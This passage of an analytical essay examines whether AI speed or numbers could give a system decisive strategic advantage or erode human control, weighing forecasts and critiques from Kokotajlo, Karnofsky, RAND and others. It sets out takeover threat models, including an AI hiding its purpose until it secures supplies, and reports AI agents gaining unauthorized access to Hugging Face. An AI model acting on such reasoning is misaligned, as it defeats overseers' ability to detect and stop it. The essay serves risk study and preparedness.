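The speed of the opponent's last bid made no clear difference to whether people kept bidding. But no opponent in the experiment was superhumanly fast. Ferraz and Houf trained the agents to respond at a human pace, and the agents took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 for people. People might give up sooner or bid more carelessly if every bid drew a reply within a millisecond.

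People who bid less do not necessarily do better. Pairs in which someone expected an optimal player were 4.6 percentage points less likely to finish with both sides in profit. In a contest like chicken, the owner of a machine might advertise its skill to make people give way. Restraint helps most when people can leave the contest with little loss, or when someone can change its rules, as exchanges do with trading halts and batch auctions.

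### Machines on both sides

A slower party can also get a fast machine of its own. Fortnow and Whang pointed out that people in business and finance often already have powerful computers to help them choose their strategies. In the attack on KataGo, too, a machine found the weakness before a person used it.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a similar aid for network security. AI agents that test a network for weaknesses produce long records of what they tried. Experts can take hours or days to turn the records of one exercise into an attack graph, a map of the routes an intruder could take. In the new system, a language model draws the graph, so the analysis can keep up with the testing.

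A machine ally can let a slower party act while it still matters again. If both sides respond in 10 milliseconds, neither has a speed advantage, and the result depends on the quality of their decisions and what each side started with. In a race for a single prize, though, the ally has to be the fastest.

People may not be able to follow what a machine ally is doing. Suppose two machines exchange a move and a reply every tenth of a second, and a person needs ten seconds to understand each exchange. One hour would contain 36,000 exchanges, which would take the person 100 hours to understand.

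The person could read a summary instead, but a machine would have to write it and might get it wrong. The language model that draws the attack graphs sometimes includes loops that the method forbids, even after careful instructions. METR's investigators had the same trouble when they used AI agents to read the records of the break-in at Hugging Face.

People can set automatic limits in advance, so that no one has to react in the moment. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. An automatic stop at $10 million would have ended the losses in about a minute. But such a limit is also a commitment, and an opponent who learns of it may try to trigger it.

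An ally may also have the same weaknesses as the opponent's machine. The ring attack has worked on several Go programs from different developers, so a second program checking KataGo's moves might have missed the danger too. People can easily see how to save the ring, so a slow human check would have helped KataGo more than another fast program, if the game left time for it.

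## From winning contests to controlling outcomes

A Go program that beats a champion controls nothing beyond the board. Some writers nevertheless think that a large enough lead in speed could give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. They rarely spell out every step, but the argument needs five premises:

1. An AI system can do in days the thinking that takes its opponents months.
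2. The extra thinking turns into better technology, better plans or more resources.
3. Rivals can't copy the results or catch up before the system uses them.
4. A lead of that size is enough to defeat all opponents together.
5. The people who control the system's electricity and hardware don't shut it down in time.

### A lead multiplied by speed

Suppose an AI system thinks *s* times as fast as a person, and its rivals will need a calendar time *L* to build one equally fast. During its lead, the system gets

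thinking time = *s* × *L*

Three months at 50 times human speed gives 50 × 3 = 150 months, or 12.5 years.

| Calendar lead | Thinking time at 10 times human speed | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 weeks | 50 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Three months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 25 years |
| One year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |

These speeds come from *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

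The head start stops growing once a rival has an equally fast system, because both then gain 50 years of thinking per calendar year. One year later, the leader has had 62.5 years of thinking and the rival 50, a lead of 25%. After ten years, the totals are 512.5 and 500, and the lead is 2.5%. A leader therefore has to turn its extra thinking into a lasting advantage fairly soon.

Extra thinking time does not produce a proportional amount of finished work, though. Amodei adds that the physical world and other software may respond too slowly for such a system to use its full speed. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, estimates the loss. In it, a company runs 200,000 copies of a model that together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The company's research speeds up only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns from extra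 programming. A three-month lead would then give each programmer 7.5 years of work but the company only one year of progress. This is a forecast, but the forecasters expect AI to advance very quickly, so they had no obvious reason to understate the gain.

Extra time may also help one thinker more than another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research in which AI agents outperformed human experts on short research engineering tasks, but people gained more from additional hours. Today's agents can work productively for much longer, but multiplying hours by speed still treats every hour as equally useful.

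### Whether a leader can stay ahead

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, had earlier argued that faster progress makes the same calendar lead more valuable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years before. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which would give it an expected score of 91%. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is

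30 ÷ 10 = 3 years, or 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

A company could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at at least 30%, given progress of the kind Christiano described.

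Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year. The rival is one year behind. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival finds those ideas in about five weeks. He compares the projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time between them stays at three seconds. If most useful discoveries are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

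A tenfold acceleration cuts the lead needed from 30 years to 3 but can also cut an existing lead of 3 years to 0.3, so the two effects roughly cancel. A leader gains from speed mainly if it speeds up more than its rivals do. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a rapid transition would probably have a large enough lead.

Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he does not accept that a small project could. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide to Bostrom's book, he writes that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became 1,000 times as productive. Kokotajlo replies in his review that a company would not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

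The record of actual leads is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes American policymakers for assuming that a temporary lead will become permanent. It cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the mathematics test MATH, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. Some of that narrowing was inevitable, since a leader that scores close to 100% cannot stay 24 points ahead of a rival that keeps improving. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies keep private, so they would miss a secret lead.

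It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough during very rapid progress, even against nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent that has today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength may also depend mainly on how many drones and other weapons a country has. The objection seems strong for two large countries that both have factories and nuclear missiles. A country that can still launch a few of those missiles can deter an attack without matching the leader's technology.

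### Many copies instead of one fast mind

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without superhuman intelligence or speed. He imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so by the estimates he uses, its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

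More copies of a mind can do more work in parallel, while a faster mind finishes sequential work sooner. If a project consists of steps that must follow one another and would take ten years at human speed, one mind at 50 times human speed finishes it in about ten weeks, but 300 million copies at human speed still need ten years. If the job is instead to inspect ten million machines, at one day of work each, the copies finish in a day and the fast mind needs almost 550 years.

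Making many attempts can also compensate for a low chance of success on each one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI agent can be worth using even if its chance of success per attempt is a tiny fraction of a good human team's, because each attempt is so cheap. With enough independent attempts, as when trying to break into a network, at least one can become likely to succeed. Strategic advantage would then depend less on scarce experts and more on computers and energy.

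But copies of one model are not independent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and having hundreds of agents did not correct the mistake. Someone also has to recognize the one good result among a thousand. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that the workers would be useful outside certain sectors. It still says an AI takeover is plausible, and that Karnofsky's argument doesn't need such large numbers.

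Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. In that case, he says, a balance of power between companies or countries gives little protection, because the AI systems on every side belong to the same conspiracy. Without that cooperation, the number of AI systems matters much less, because a hundred million copies guarding a country's computers would be working against the attackers.

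### What an AI system needs from people

An AI system runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

The physical scientist Michael Vermeer led a team at RAND that asked whether AI could cause human extinction. His article, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists four things it would need:

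- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but found it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them. Faster thinking might help with persuasion and concealment, but it would not keep a power station running after the engineers had gone.

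Taking control would be much easier than causing extinction, because a system that kept people alive could still depend on them and would need only some of them to cooperate. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter pointed out that the conquistadors, though few, had many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. Karnofsky expects that an AI system could also earn money and pay people to hold property or run computers for it. Any of these people could change sides or talk to the authorities, so their help would reduce the system's dependence on humans without ending it.

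Robots could further reduce an AI's dependence on people. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. However, they count drones and cars as robots, and a car cannot do work such as repairing a power transformer. To replace people, robots would have to maintain the power supply, the chip factories and one another. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for specialized tasks, which would make it harder for them to replace people, but acknowledge that restricting general-purpose robots could have an economic cost.

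The window condition applies here too, because a hostile system would have to secure its own supplies before people cut them off. Suppose the robots and power plants it needs take two years to build, and people need one month to shut the system down once they understand what it is doing. The system would then have to hide its purpose for about 23 months. Thinking 100 times as fast would shorten the planning, but the building would still take two years.

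Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not need to hurry, since people who have lost control will probably not regain it. This is a good answer to the argument that slow construction would protect people. It also makes speed less important, because the AI could take decades. Speed would matter most while people could still stop the AI.

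### How quickly people could respond

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world.

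Not knowing who the attacker was caused trouble in every exercise, because the best responses were incompatible. The players wanted to mobilize against China if it had attacked, but wanted its help with containment if an AI system had acted alone. They also judged that the government had little ability to shut down the affected machines and no detailed plan for doing so.

At 50 times human speed, that week would give an AI system almost a year of thinking. But the designers chose the length of the delay, so the exercises don't measure how long an investigation would take. The players identified several steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised, which gives some idea of what officials could settle beforehand.

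In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue, which shows why a threshold matters.

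Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that researchers have written much about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. His framework covers containing the system, neutralizing the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. Preparing for a loss of control gives people more time to respond, so it helps even if they never get faster.

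Defenders may get faster too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, points out that the AI 2027 scenario has extraordinary technologies emerging by 2030 while society's defences change little. A world able to build such technologies so quickly could also deploy systems that detect new diseases early. Buterin is right that a forecast should assume that both attackers and defenders get faster. Still, an attacker can act alone, while many defences work only after governments and companies agree to install them.

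### Losing control without an attack

People could lose control even if no AI system opposed them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out this possibility in four steps. AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them less control. Change could become so fast that human choices hardly matter. A future that people are not steering is likely to be bad for them.

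A committee that spends 160 hours a month reviewing proposals can study every detail if it receives only one. With 50 proposals, it has just over three hours for each, and with 1,000, it has less than ten minutes. No one has defeated the committee or taken away its powers, and it still signs every decision, but by then it mostly approves what a machine has recommended.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments:

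- AI may not accelerate progress much more than other kinds of technology.
- Deliberate steering may play little part in whether civilizations survive.
- AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them.
- The destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so the burden of proof should be high.
- The argument seems to apply to many technologies, including ones that turned out not to be worth worrying about.

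The last two are good reasons not to jump from a loss of control to extinction, but they don't rule out the smaller claim that people would make worse decisions. Faster detection would help the committee only if its members also had time to think about what the machines detected. The committee could gain that time by limiting how many proposals it accepts, as an exchange does by halting trading, but a company or country that did this alone might fall behind its competitors.

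How much warning people get depends on whether the change is sudden. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a gradual view, in which AI speeds up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, which would give people years of warning. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects control to slip "gradually, and then suddenly", in which case a long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, adds that warnings need calendar time to affect research and policy. Legislators can pass a law if two years separate the first serious incident from far more dangerous systems, but if the gap is two weeks, they may still be debating what happened.

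### Access and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system's abilities are different from its power to change the world, and that greater intelligence would not lead more or less automatically to control. Human power, in their view, comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. A program that could run a bank very well has no power over a bank that has not given it access to the accounts. People can limit that power by auditing what systems do, installing automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the access its task requires.

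They also expect people to hand important work over to AI slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but they expect the full effects to take decades. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Farrell and Shalizi (*AI as Social Technology*, 2026) similarly criticize writers who treat AI as a magical solvent for human institutions.

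*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. The history of electricity cannot settle this, because power stations never tried to get around their operators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did gain unauthorized access to computer systems, but they lost it within days, and such access is far short of control over a country's institutions.

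The argument from access is weaker where people compete. An army that believes "speed wins" has a reason to let its software act with fewer checks, and so does a company whose rivals have already removed such checks. An AI system could gain much power this way without taking it by force, and its owners might find that power hard to take back.
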